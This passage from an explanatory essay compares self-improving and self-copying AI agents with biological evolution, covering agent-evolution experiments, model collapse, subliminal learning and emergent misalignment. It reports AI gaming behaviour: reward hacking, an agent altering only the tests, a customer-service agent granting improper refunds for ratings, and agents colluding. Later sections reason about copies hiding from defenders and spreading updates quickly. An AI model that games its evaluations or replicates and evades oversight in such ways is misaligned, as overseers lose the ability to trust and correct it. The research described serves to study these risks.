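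After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks from SWE-bench, which involve fixing real software, compared with 20% for the original agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improved agents could view a few lines of a file at a time and replace a single phrase. They also made several attempts at a task and had a model choose the best one.

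Zhang and colleagues then removed parts of the method to see which mattered. The Polyglot scores below are for a subset of 50 tasks, on which the original agent scored 14%.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The original agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The program keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

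When the original agent wrote every change, the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 of the 30 points. Letting improved agents write the changes accounts for the other 11. The archive, which let the program return to any earlier agent, made a larger difference. Without it, every change built on the latest version, good or bad, and the agents hardly improved. Two of the final winner's ancestors had scored worse than their own parents. Zhang and colleagues checked the full method's consistency only on Polyglot, with three runs that each cost much less than a SWE-bench run, so the SWE-bench comparisons are less certain.

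Only 51.3% of the new agents could still edit code, so deliberate edits broke the program about half the time, whereas random errors always broke Hintze's unpadded programs. When the original agent wrote every change, only 32.5% of the new agents could still edit code, so the improved agents were also better at making changes that did not break the program.

A formula written by the researchers determined how often each agent became a parent. An agent with benchmark score $\alpha$ and $n$ working children had a chance proportional to

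$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}}\times\frac{1}{1+n}$$

An agent that scored 50% and had no children was about ten times as likely to become a parent as a childless agent that scored 20%. After the stronger agent had nine working children, its chance was about the same as the weaker agent's. This formula therefore determined the agents' fitness, in the sense of expected offspring.

Changes to a scaffold are not tied to one model, so Zhang and colleagues tested the best agents with other models. On SWE-bench, the evolved agent raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 19% to 59.5%. On Polyglot, two other models gained only about one percentage point each, which is weak evidence that the improvements carry over.

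### AIDE2

Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, applied the loop to an agent that improves other programs, for example by making a machine-learning model more accurate, and called the system AIDE2. Each version of the agent had the same dollar budget, so it could not raise its score by spending more. It had access only to public scores while working on a task, and the program used a grade based on hidden data to decide which versions to keep.

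In eight days the system proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco AI, which built the system, had spent two years developing a similar agent by hand, and that agent scored 0.749. On four other benchmarks not used in the selection, the final version matched or beat the hand-built agent. Two repeat runs also produced improvements but accepted only two and four rewrites.

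The hand-built agent wrote all 99 rewrites using a stronger model, and the agent being improved wrote none. To test whether an improved agent would do this job better, Srikanth and colleagues put the version from step 47 in charge of three further runs and the hand-built agent in charge of three more. The average final grades were 0.780 and 0.782, respectively, and they call the result inconclusive. The experiment therefore shows that one agent can redesign another, but not that each improvement makes the next one easier.

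In one of the four benchmarks, the agents had to improve a weather-forecasting program. Two improved versions of the agent made the same kind of change in each of their three attempts, with nearly identical gains. The original agent and the hand-built one found a comparable solution in at most one attempt each, and their results varied widely. Luria and Delbrück would have expected this contrast, because a directed response gives similar results in parallel trials, while chance discovery produces jackpots. The parallel is loose, since these were edits to a weather program and not inherited changes to the agent.

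The final agent also contained changes that had no effect. One accepted rewrite added a rule to avoid choosing solutions that had scored well by luck, but when Srikanth and colleagues replayed the rule over the later tests, it had never changed a choice. Neutral mutations spread in organisms in the same way when they are part of a genome that selection favours for other reasons.

One scoring script failed an agent on every test case if a single case crashed, and the final agent included a patch that prevented this. The patch was legitimate, but some of the rise in the grade may have come from it rather than from better research. It cannot explain the gains on the other four benchmarks. The agents' rate of reward hacking, which means raising a measured score without achieving the real goal, also fell from 55% to 32%, compared with 39% for the hand-built agent. With only 38 test cases, the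 difference between 32% and 39% is about three cases.

### Learning from rejected versions

A rejected version leaves no descendants, but the records of its tests can still inform later changes. Yan, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *The View from Nowhere*, noticed that in one run of an earlier method, the versions had together solved nine more of 60 tasks than the best single version. They designed Population-Centered Evolution to use information from all the versions. Before each change, a model compares how all the versions so far have done on a task, including those the program will never use as parents. It writes a short summary of the pattern, and a second step checks the summary against the chosen parent's code and proposes a change.

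One task had 17 records. Six versions had solved it, ten had submitted an empty answer, and one had changed only the tests. Agents could evidently finish without checking that they had produced anything. The next version checked whether its answer was empty and, if so, tried again.

Over ten generations of two new agents each, the score rose from 52.0% to 72.1% on SWE-bench and from 65.1% to 96.7% on Polyglot. The earlier method, with the same models and the same number of generations, reached 68.9% and 90.8%. The new method also processed 36% less text on SWE-bench and 59% less on Polyglot. The Darwin Gödel Machine's lower scores are not comparable because it used older models.

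Further tests on Polyglot showed that comparing the versions' records mattered more than the amount of information the model received. When the model received a separate summary of each version's record, the best agent solved at most about 93% of the search tasks. When it received a pattern drawn from all the records together, the best agent solved at least 98%. Organisms have no counterpart to this comparison, because a mutation that kills its carrier gives the survivors no information.

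In all three experiments, the models' weights stayed fixed, and people chose the tests and supplied the computing power. One run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Its agents could not change the archive or the formula for choosing parents. Some newer systems relax these limits. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) mentions Hyperagents, which can edit the procedure by which they modify themselves, and *RSI-Anything* (2026) mentions ScienceBuddy, which combines changes to the scaffold with further training of the model. Researchers disagree about whether such loops still count as Darwinian evolution.

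### Model families on Hugging Face

People have been modifying models deliberately on a much larger scale. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share them. Many of the models are modified versions of others on the site, so the researchers could draw family trees. They compared the models' published descriptions, not their weights, and treated details such as licence, languages and task as inherited traits.

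Related models resembled each other more than random pairs did, as in biology. But two models fine-tuned from the same parent were more alike than either was to the parent. Rare, undirected mutation would produce the opposite. Suppose that each child independently changes a trait to the same new value with probability $p$. A child then differs from its parent with probability $p$, and two siblings differ from each other with probability

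$$2p(1-p)$$

Siblings are more like each other than like their parent only if more than half of the children make the same change to a trait. If 10% of children make the change, two siblings differ 18% of the time, and a child differs from its parent 10% of the time. If 90% make it, siblings still differ 18% of the time, but a child differs from its parent 90% of the time.

The changes also went mostly one way. The licence changed in 15% of cases where one model derived from another, and 84% of those changes followed a single ordering, broadly from restrictive to permissive. Some of these changes may have broken the terms of the parent's licence. The stated task changed in 23% of cases, and 95% of those changes followed one ordering. Descendants of models that supported many languages tended to list only English. Merged models, which Laufer and colleagues compare to the offspring of sexual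 reproduction, were rare, and the researchers excluded them from the comparison of relatives.

Laufer and colleagues conclude that mutation in these families is fast and directed. They call it directed because the changes mostly go one way, but that would also be true of a strong mutational bias. Some of the resemblance between siblings may come from shared software, since about 30% of the derived models had descriptions that were at least partly generated automatically. Fine-tuning is deliberate, but people decided on it, so the study shows how fast inherited traits can change when developers choose the changes. It doesn't show how models would change themselves.

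## Where copying errors and accumulating damage come back

A checksum catches copying errors only when the copy is meant to be identical to the original. It doesn't help when an agent shrinks a file to fit a smaller machine, trains a new model instead of copying the old one, or summarises its notes before handing them on. These are all lossy copying, because the offspring receives less than the parent had, or something different. Deliberate edits can do damage too, since whoever makes them checks only some of their effects.

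Small losses add up quickly if every handover loses something new. If each one keeps a share $r$ of the content, the share left after $t$ handovers is $r^t$. With 95% kept each time,

$$0.95^{20}\approx0.36$$

so 20 handovers leave 36%, and half the content has gone after 14. If each handover keeps 99%, 20 of them leave 82%.

The formula assumes that each handover loses 5% of whatever is left. If every handover dropped the same 5%, the first would cause all the loss and the other 95% would survive indefinitely. Most real losses lie between these extremes.

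### Rounding the weights

Quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits. At 4 bits per weight, the 140-gigabyte model takes about 35 gigabytes, so it fits on one AI chip instead of two. Four bits can represent only 16 values. If those values are 0.1 apart, weights of 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3, and the new file does not record which was which.

Quantisation loses this precision only once. A value already rounded to 0.3 stays 0.3 when rounded to the nearest tenth again, so later generations can be exact copies of the smaller file, which has its own checksum. Muller's ratchet, by contrast, requires new damage in every generation.

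Losses resume if the agent keeps fine-tuning the rounded weights and rounding the result. If training moves a weight from 0.3 to 0.33, rounding to one decimal place returns it to 0.3 and erases the improvement. If training moves it to 0.36, rounding makes it 0.4 and exaggerates the change. The agent can avoid both problems by leaving the rounded weights unchanged and storing what it learns in a separate, higher-precision adapter.

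### Training a new model on an old one's output

An agent that cannot access its own weights can still train another model on text it writes, a process called distillation. In Hintze's test, the new model kept only a third of its parent's margin over chance. If three generations in a row each kept that fraction, about 4% of the original margin would remain.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, followed such a chain over several generations. They fine-tuned a language model with 125 million weights on a collection of Wikipedia articles. The model then read each 64-token stretch of the articles and wrote the next 64 tokens. They fine-tuned the next model on the resulting artificial dataset, which was as large as the original, and repeated the process.

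Later models wrote more of the text to which the first model would have assigned the highest probability, but also some that it would never have produced. Shumailov and colleagues call this kind of decline model collapse, and its first sign is the loss of rare material. The decline was limited in this experiment. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) note in *Position* that perplexity on real text rose and then levelled off between 12.5% and 50% above the first model's. When Shumailov and colleagues mixed a random 10% of the original articles into each generation's training data, performance fell only slightly.

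The main cause is chance, as in genetic drift. Suppose that one text in 10,000 concerns a rare disease and the parent writes 10,000 texts. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the disease, in which case the child learns nothing about it and cannot pass it on. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, calculated that the number of generations before a word disappears is roughly proportional to how often it occurred in the original text.

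*Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* had already compared this process to drift when Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, worked out the comparison in detail. If a model simply reproduces the frequencies in its training samples, its topics drift exactly as the red and blue replicators did in the example of ten offspring with random parents. Let $H$ be the probability that two random samples concern different topics. With $n$ samples per generation, its average value after $t$ generations is

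$$H_t=H_0\left(1-\frac1n\right)^t$$

With 200 samples, this measure of diversity halves in about 140 generations, and with 10,000 samples, in about 6,900. Rare topics disappear much sooner. Real networks can also lose diversity faster or slower than the formula predicts. In one of Gilestro's experiments, an image generator trained on its own output went from producing thirty kinds of image to one within fifteen generations.

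Gilestro likens the permanent part of this loss to Muller's ratchet, because once every copy has lost a topic, there is no copy left to restore it from. But the ratchet needs a steady supply of harmful mutations, which Gilestro's model does not include. A topic can vanish through sampling alone, even if it is useful.

### Keeping the original data

In their harsher test, Shumailov and colleagues discarded the original articles after the first generation. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared discarding earlier data with keeping all of it. They trained a series of small language models, with 9 to 125 million weights, on a collection of simple children's stories. Each model wrote a new collection of the same size, which either replaced the old stories or was added to them. The error on held-out stories rose from generation to generation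 when the old stories were replaced, but stayed level or fell when the stories accumulated.

The accumulating models also had more stories to train on, so Gerstgrasser and colleagues ran a third version in which the dataset grew just as fast but contained only the latest model's stories. The models still got worse, though more slowly, so the original stories mattered as well as the amount of text.

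A simple linear model shows why. Let chance errors in the first dataset add one unit to the squared error. If each dataset replaces the last, every generation adds another unit, and the total after 20 generations is 20. If the data accumulate, the newest batch makes up only $1/i$ of the pool in generation $i$. Its errors shift the result by only $1/i$ as much, and so add $1/i^2$ to the squared error. The total is at most

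$$1+\frac14+\frac19+\frac1{16}+\dots=\frac{\pi^2}{6}\approx1.64$$

however long the chain. In the third version, generation $i$ has $i$ times as much data but all of it is new, so it adds $1/i$. That sum reaches 3.6 after 20 generations and has no upper limit.

Accumulation did not prevent every loss. In an image generator trained on photographs of faces, error still rose slowly, and the later models seemed to stop drawing glasses and accessories. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that accumulation prevents collapse only under certain mathematical conditions, and that biased selection of which samples to keep can speed up collapse.

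Some of the dispute is over what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one image experiment, error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The team that ran it called this collapse because the error had risen at all, whereas Gerstgrasser and colleagues disagreed because it had stopped rising. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter standard still and shows that if as little as 1% of the training data is synthetic, adding more data may stop improving the model. A lineage could therefore avoid getting steadily worse and still never match a model trained only on real data.

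How much original data does a lineage need? In Gilestro's model the number of real samples per generation matters, and their share of the total hardly does. With $m$ real samples among many synthetic ones, diversity settles at a fraction

$$\frac{2m}{2m+1}$$

of its original level. One real sample per generation keeps two thirds of it and ten keep 95%. Conservation biologists have a similar rule that one migrant per generation keeps a small population from losing most of its genetic diversity. But this is an average that rare topics barely affect. To have even a 63% chance of including a topic that occurs once in 10,000 samples, each generation needs 10,000 real samples.

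Carrying all the original training data would burden an agent that copies itself. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, which at about four bytes each take up 60,000 gigabytes, over 400 times the size of the file for the 70-billion-weight model. A small sample would be easy to carry and would protect common knowledge if the agent copied it exactly.

Another remedy is to have an outside judge filter the synthetic data. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained an image generator for 40 rounds on its own images of handwritten digits. The digits became clearer with a filter but degraded badly without one. Their mathematical analysis of a simpler model suggests that a filtered lineage eventually converges on the judge's knowledge, in which case it also acquires the judge's mistakes.

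### Notes passed from agent to agent

An agent can copy its notes exactly, but the notes grow, and a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. Eventually the agent has to summarise them.

Several groups have studied what happens to text that passes through a chain of language models. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) took its design from experiments on human culture. One model read a text and wrote its own version, the next model saw only that version, and so on. The researchers tracked how toxic, positive, difficult and long the texts became. Biases too small to notice in one version built up along the chain and pulled texts towards "attractors", which depended on the model and its instructions.

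Rewriting changes a text less as it approaches an attractor, the form that the model tends to write anyway, so the loss slows instead of continuing at 5% per step. But every lineage of notes that passes through the same model may drift towards the same style and emphasis, whatever its original content. Mixing models does not necessarily help. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), where models translated texts back and forth between languages, chains with more languages or more models often distorted the text more.

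Summaries can also become more confident than the evidence allows. In *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026), models repeatedly rewrote their own text. The overall distortion built up towards more certainty, while shifts towards less certainty stayed roughly constant along the chain of rewrites, at under 15% for four of the five models. An agent's note that a server may be blocking large files could become a note that it does block them, and the agent's descendants would then stop trying to transfer such files.

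*Lost Before Translation* (2026) passed texts through 100 steps and then gave people either the original or the final version. The changes could go unnoticed, and readers sometimes preferred the final version.

The agents in Anthropic's test got better results with their notes, but they also attempted the tasks, so they could presumably correct bad notes and add new ones. Agents that rewrite notes without testing them don't have that opportunity. An agent can also keep the full notes in an archive and hand down a summary that says where to find them. The archive takes little storage because text files are small.

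### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Lossy copying can add traits as well as lose them. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. In one experiment, they instructed a teacher model to love cats and had it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything but numbers, then fine-tuned a student model on the rest. The student then named cats as its favourite animal more often than it had before fine-tuning.

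In a lineage that reproduces by distillation, a parent's quirk could reach its offspring through training data that looks harmless. Screening the data for unwanted content would not catch the quirk. In organisms, a harmful gene can similarly spread because it sits next to a useful one, but a geneticist can find the harmful gene in the sequence.

The effect may be less general than it first appeared. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports a repeat of the experiment with open-weight models, in which the effect depended on the width of the adapter's matrices. The researchers tried to pass on a liking for wolves, which the student named 8.9% of the time before training. After training, it named them 1% of the time with adapters 2 numbers wide, 50.4% with 32, and 10.3% with 512. The effect disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights.

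The effect also depended on the prompt. During training, the students had seen a standard opening instruction that told the model its name. When the final test omitted that instruction, the figure fell from 50.4% to 12.9%. Nief and colleagues found no effect in Llama 3.1, and they conclude that subliminal learning is an unreliable channel. Cloud and colleagues found it consistently in several OpenAI models, but OpenAI does not disclose how it fine-tunes them, so outsiders cannot check whether the same explanation applies.

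### When the evaluator makes mistakes

Directed variation aims only at what the evaluator measures, and the evaluator can be wrong. Suppose that 5% of an agent's proposed edits are improvements, and that its test passes 90% of good edits and 10% of bad ones. Out of 1,000 edits, 50 are good and 950 are bad. The test passes 45 of the good ones and 95 of the bad ones, so the share of accepted edits that are improvements is

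$$\frac{0.05\times0.9}{0.05\times0.9+0.95\times0.1}=\frac{45}{140}\approx32\%$$

About two thirds of the accepted changes are therefore bad, although the test is right nine times in ten. If the bad edits do harm, the lineage still improves only if the average improvement is more than 2.1 times as large as the average harm, because it accepts 95 bad edits for every 45 good ones. (A real test would probably catch large harms more often than small ones, which would help.)

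The result depends heavily on how rare good edits are. Once an agent has made the obvious improvements, perhaps only 1% of its new edits help. Out of 1,000 edits, the same test then accepts 9 good ones and 99 bad ones, so only 8% of the accepted edits are improvements. A lineage could improve at first and later decline, even if the test stays the same.

Here small amounts of damage build up much as they do in Haigh's model of the ratchet. But a developer can make the test stricter, while an organism has no comparable way to retest a mutation before passing it on. If the test's errors are random, requiring each edit to pass twice raises the share of accepted edits that are improvements from 32% to 81%, though it also raises the share of good edits rejected from 10% to 19%.

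Repeating a test is useless, however, if the damage lies in something the test does not measure.

### Side effects of fine-tuning

When fine-tuning improves one skill, it changes weights that other skills also use. If the new training data contains no examples of those other skills, nothing corrects the damage. Machine-learning researchers call severe cases catastrophic forgetting. Strains of *Shigella* probably lost their genes for making amino acids in a similar way, since their human hosts supply those amino acids.

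*Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) treats model collapse as a case of forgetting. A model's own output gives it no new information about the world, so any change from training on that output counts as forgetting under the paper's definition. Replay, which mixes old training examples in with the new ones, helps for much the same reason as keeping the original data.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, measured how self-training affects a model's safety. They coined the word "misevolution" for self-improvement that unintentionally goes wrong. One method they tested, Absolute Zero, has a model invent programming problems and learn by solving them. Every model they tested became less safe after training on data it had generated itself, although that data contained nothing openly harmful. Safety declined gradually in the two models they checked every ten steps over 200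 steps. Extra safety training afterwards raised one model's share of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before self-training.

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour far outside the subject of the training data. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained models to write computer code with security flaws and found that the models then gave harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions. They named this emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) gives their rates of such answers as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48 fixed in advance. When the team presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared. What the model learned therefore seems to have depended on the apparent intention behind the code rather than the code itself.

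The effect also appears outside code. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) fine-tuned a 70-billion-weight Llama model on risky financial advice, and its rate of misaligned answers rose from 0 to 40.7%. Adjusting the model's internal signals towards honesty while it ran reduced the rate to 20–25%. Preventing the damage was easier than repairing it. In the persona study, researchers found a pattern of internal activity that the models already had before fine-tuning. When they blocked it throughout training, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, and when they added it to a model without that training, up to 45.4% of its answers became misaligned.

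*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) says that researchers still disagree about why such narrow training has such broad effects, and that the effect occurs across model families and sizes, even with rank-1 adapters. In genetics, a gene that affects several traits is called pleiotropic, and breeders who select for one trait often change others. Emergent misalignment resembles pleiotropy more than it resembles the ratchet, because it results from one round of training rather than a long series of small accidents.

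### Agents that drift as they learn

An agent's behaviour can also change while its weights stay the same. Shao and colleagues let a coding agent work on real software problems for three rounds and write down strategies that had helped. The agent refused 99.4% of requests to write harmful code before this, but only 54.4% with the strategies in its prompt. Telling it to treat its notes as references rather than rules raised the refusal rate to 66.9%.

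In another test, a customer-service agent kept a record of its conversations and customers' ratings. Its behaviour remained stable for about 50 rounds. Then it granted an unreasonable request for a refund and received a high rating, and by round 60 it was using refunds to get good ratings. A single event caused most of the damage here, whereas the damage from self-training had built up gradually.

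Changes to how an agent organises its work can have similar effects. Shao and colleagues used an automatic method to improve a programming system over 20 rounds, with an evaluator that measured only programming skill. The winning version produced three answers and chose the best, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's improved agents did. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, partly because the selection step tended to choose detailed answers, and working malicious code is more detailed than a harmless imitation.

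*Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which an agent's rewards pulled it away from what its developers had taught it. The agent could solve each mathematics problem with a programming tool, which subtracted 0.7 units from its reward, or without the tool, which subtracted 0.2. A correct answer earned 1.2 units on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. On easy problems the agent usually succeeded either way, for a net reward of 1.0 without the tool and 0.5 with it. On hard problems, using the tool increased the expected net reward whenever it raised the chance of success by more than 10 percentage points.

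The agents saw the results of up to five easy problems and then attempted hard ones. Two versions of the model Qwen3-4B had already been trained to favor tool use, by methods called DPO and GRPO.

| Model | Tool use at start | Tool use at end | Accuracy at start | Accuracy at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% | 47.1% | 32.5% | 25.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% | 24.8% | 54.8% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-4B with DPO | 59.2% | 28.7% | 62.4% | 49.0% |
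| Qwen3-4B with GRPO | 57.3% | 17.2% | 59.2% | 45.2% |

The two trained versions started ahead and finished slightly behind the untrained one. Accuracy fluctuated between rounds, so the small differences at the end may be due to chance, but tool use clearly fell in all three Qwen versions.

A second experiment put eight agents together and let each decide whether to collude. The colluders' capital grew by 20% if enough agents colluded and shrank by 20% otherwise. When success required four colluders, 76.8% of untrained agents colluded, compared with 35.7% after GRPO training against it. The rate then climbed over three rounds as agents saw collusion succeed. When success required six or eight, early attempts failed and collusion often fell almost to zero. This kind of drift can thus correct itself when the environment doesn't reward it. Training held up better in a bargaining game, where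 the DPO-trained model mostly kept to its assigned role for all six rounds while the untrained model increasingly departed from it.

These experiments were short and the researchers chose the rewards, so the figures are weak evidence of how fast agents would drift in ordinary use. The experiments do show that exact copying can make the problem worse, because an agent that copies its files after such a change gives every offspring the notes that caused it.

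### What an archived copy can undo

An archive of old versions makes such damage reversible, unlike the ratchet. For Han's agents, deleting the notes would be enough.

Someone has to notice the damage before it can be repaired. Suppose an edit makes an agent fail one in every 1,000 tasks it used to solve. A test with 60 tasks has only a 6% chance of including one it now fails, and raising that chance to 95% takes about 3,000 tasks. Meanwhile the agent may have made many copies, and repairing the lineage means reaching all of them. The agent itself may not notice the damage if the edit changed how it judges its own work, because the new version may score better by the new standard.

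Finding the faulty edit is easier. A developer with 100 archived versions in sequence can test the middle one, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. This takes about seven tests if the damage came from one edit and shows up reliably.

Restoring an earlier version also discards what the lineage has learned since. If the edits were separate pieces of text or code, the developer can often remove the bad one and keep the rest. That does not work for full fine-tuning, but merging offers a partial solution. In one of Gilestro's experiments, which followed a population of models for six generations, merging a model with its own stored ancestor gave better results in every run than merging it with another current model.

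The old version also has to suit present conditions. An agent restored from a year-old copy might rely on expired passwords, software whose commands have changed, or a security hole since patched. Its fitness could be zero even though its files are identical to the ones that once worked.

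## How fast a population adapts when variation is random and when it is chosen

When conditions change, the version that did best before may stop working. How fast the population adapts then depends on how soon a better version arises and how quickly it spreads. Both steps are slow in organisms, even if a single mutation would solve the problem.

### Surviving while rare

A new mutation starts in one individual, so chance can easily eliminate it. Ronald Fisher calculated the odds in 1922. *Fisher's historic 1922 paper On the dominance ratio* explains his main insight, that one can study the carriers of a very rare mutation without considering the rest of the population.

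Suppose that the population stays the same size, so that an ordinary individual leaves one offspring on average, while a carrier leaves $1+s$. Let the actual number vary by chance, following a Poisson distribution, and let $p$ be the probability that a carrier's line survives. The line dies out only if the lines of all its offspring do, which gives

$$1-p=e^{-(1+s)p}$$

For small $s$, the solution is about $2s$, which geneticists call Haldane's formula. A mutation that raises fitness by 5% has about a 10% chance of surviving. About 90% of such mutations disappear, many of them within one generation, because a carrier has a 35% chance of leaving no offspring.

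The factor of 2 depends on how organisms reproduce. *Haldane’s formula in Cannings models* gives the general rule as $2s$ divided by the variance in the number of offspring. For cells that divide in two, the factor is closer to 2.8. The rule also fails for large advantages. At $s=0.5$, $2s$ is 100%, but the equation gives a survival probability of 58%.

Once a mutation has about $1/s$ carriers (20 in this example), chance is unlikely to eliminate it, and geneticists say that it has established. Let $m$ be the probability that an individual acquires such a mutation in one generation. A population of $N$ individuals produces $Nm$ of them per generation, and a share $2s$ of those establish, so the average wait is

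$$\frac{1}{2Nms}$$

generations. With a million individuals, $m$ at one in a billion and $s=0.05$, a useful mutation arises every 1,000 generations and one in ten establishes, so the wait is 10,000 generations.

An agent that redesigns itself can avoid most of this wait. AIDE2 accepted seven rewrites in eight days. An agent can also start a new version on many machines at once instead of just one. If it starts 100 copies of a version with a 5% advantage, the chance that all 100 lines die out is about one in 19,000.

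But the agent has to recognise the improvement first, and tests are noisy. Suppose the old version solves 50% of tasks and the new one 52.5%, an improvement of one twentieth. If the two versions attempt separate random tasks, each needs about 3,200 for the difference to be twice its standard error, the typical size of a chance difference. The Darwin Gödel Machine gave each working agent 60 tasks, which would make the standard error about nine percentage points. Giving both versions the same tasks reduces the noise, but small gains still take many tasks to detect. Natural selection needs no separate test, because it acts through differences in how many offspring carriers and non-carriers leave over hundreds of generations. Testing is therefore much faster than selection for large improvements, but may miss small ones that selection would eventually spread.

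### Spreading through the population

An established mutation still has to displace its rivals. In each generation, the ratio of carriers to others grows by a factor of about $e^s$. To go from one carrier to all but one of the population, that ratio must rise from $1/N$ to $N$, which takes

$$\frac{2\ln N}{s}$$

generations, as Stephan (2025), in *Fixation Time for Competing Beneficial Mutations and Their Genomic Footprint*, also finds. For a million individuals and a 5% advantage, that is about 550 generations. Geneticists call such a takeover a selective sweep. *Identification and dynamics of a beneficial mutation in a long-term evolution experiment* tracked one in *E. coli*. None of 51 bacteria sampled at generation 500 carried the mutation, compared with 14 of 31 at generation 1,000 and 29 of 30 at generation 1,500.

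A sweep takes so long because the mutation can spread only as fast as its carriers outbreed the rest of the population. A software update does not have this limit, because a running agent can replace its own files. Suppose every updated agent sends the update to one other agent in each round. The number of updated agents then doubles each round and passes a million after 20 rounds. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, a 140-gigabyte weights file takes about 19 minutes to send, so 20 rounds take a little over six hours. A half-gigabyte adapter would reach the same number of agents in about a minute and a half. In the Price equation, this change belongs to the transmission term, because the updated agents have not left more offspring than the others.

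An update reaches only agents that can communicate. Copies that hide from defenders might avoid contact, since regular traffic between machines could reveal them. If a fifth of the population is out of reach and the update gives a 5% advantage, ordinary selection would take about 64 generations to reduce that fifth to 1% of the population.

Spreading an update quickly is also dangerous if the update is faulty. A harmful mutation starts in one individual and usually disappears before it spreads far, whereas a harmful update can reach a million agents in an afternoon. A cautious planner would update a few agents first and wait to see the effects, which slows adaptation somewhat.

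### Competition between improvements

A larger population produces more useful mutations, but it adapts proportionally faster only while sweeps happen one at a time. In the example, a sweep takes 550 generations and the next useful mutation establishes after 10,000, so sweeps rarely overlap. In a much larger population, a second useful mutation arises in another line before the first has taken over. Without recombination, no individual can inherit both, so at least one is lost. Geneticists call this clonal interference.

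Desai and Fisher, in *Beneficial Mutation-Selection Balance and the Effect of Linkage on Positive Selection*, calculate when this starts to matter. (This is the physicist Daniel Fisher, not Ronald Fisher.) Sweeps overlap once

$$Nm>\frac{1}{\ln(Ns)}$$

With the same mutation rate and advantage as before, that happens at roughly 70 million individuals. Well below that size, a population ten times as large adapts ten times as fast. Well above it, the gain in fitness per generation is roughly

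$$v\approx\frac{2s^2\ln(Ns)}{[\ln(s/m)]^2}$$

A population of a billion then gains 5% in fitness about every 180 generations. If the speed of adaptation had risen in proportion to population size, it would gain 5% every 10 generations. A population of a trillion gains 5% about every 130 generations, so a thousandfold increase in size raises the speed by only about 40%.

Most useful mutations arise in individuals that are already less fit than the leaders. A mutation that raises fitness by 5% does not help a line that trails the leaders by 10%, because the leaders' descendants will still displace it. Only mutations among the few fittest individuals matter in the long run. According to *The population genetics of collateral resistance and sensitivity*, mutations with benefits below a certain size have almost no chance of taking over and behave as if they were neutral. By Fisher's theorem, the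 speed of adaptation still equals the variance in fitness, but selection keeps using up that variance, and only new mutations among the leaders replace it.

### Combining improvements

Ronald Fisher and Hermann Muller saw in the early 1930s that sex reduces this competition, because recombination can bring two useful mutations together in one individual. Cooper (2007), in *Recombination Speeds Adaptation by Reducing Competition between Beneficial Mutations*, tested the idea in *E. coli* by letting some populations recombine using a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another. Recombination sped up adaptation about three times more when the mutation rate was high than when it was low. The theory predicts this difference, since mutations compete more when there are more of them. Peabody, Li and Kao (2017), in *Sexual recombination and increased mutation rate expedite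 evolution of Escherichia coli*, later identified a mating that had joined two useful mutations in a fitter offspring.

Recombination also separates good mutations from bad ones. *Microbial Experimental Evolution* describes a study of yeast in which harmful mutations spread through entire populations without recombination because they were in the same genomes as strongly beneficial ones. Populations that recombined eliminated the harmful mutations.

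Sexual reproduction reduces interference but does not eliminate it. Stephan estimates that in an African fruit fly population, about 20 other strongly favoured mutations could arise on the same chromosome during a single sweep. About seven of them would arise while the first mutation was still rare, when interference is strongest.

Agents can combine improvements they found separately, so they don't have to compete. If one has rewritten the code that searches files and another has added a web browser, a third can install both changes the same day. Organisms that mate shuffle their genes at random and may break up a good combination, whereas an agent can choose which edits to join, test the result and keep the originals.

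Some edits don't combine, however. Both may change the same lines of code, or one may remove something that the other needs. Suppose that any two edits have a 5% chance of clashing. Ten edits form 45 pairs, and the chance that none of the pairs clashes is

$$0.95^{45}\approx10\%$$

Testing every combination of ten edits would take 1,024 tests. Adding the edits one at a time takes only ten, but the result may depend on their order, because an edit accepted early can rule out a better one later. Changes to weights are harder to combine, since merging usually requires models with a common ancestor. If agents cannot exchange files, their separate improvements compete, as they do in bacteria without plasmids.

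### Crossing a fitness valley

Two changes can be harmful separately but helpful together. *How Often Do Protein Genes Navigate Valleys of Low Fitness?* mentions parts of a protein that touch each other. A change to either part can spoil the fit, and a matching change to the other restores it. The two working versions are peaks in the fitness landscape, with a valley between them.

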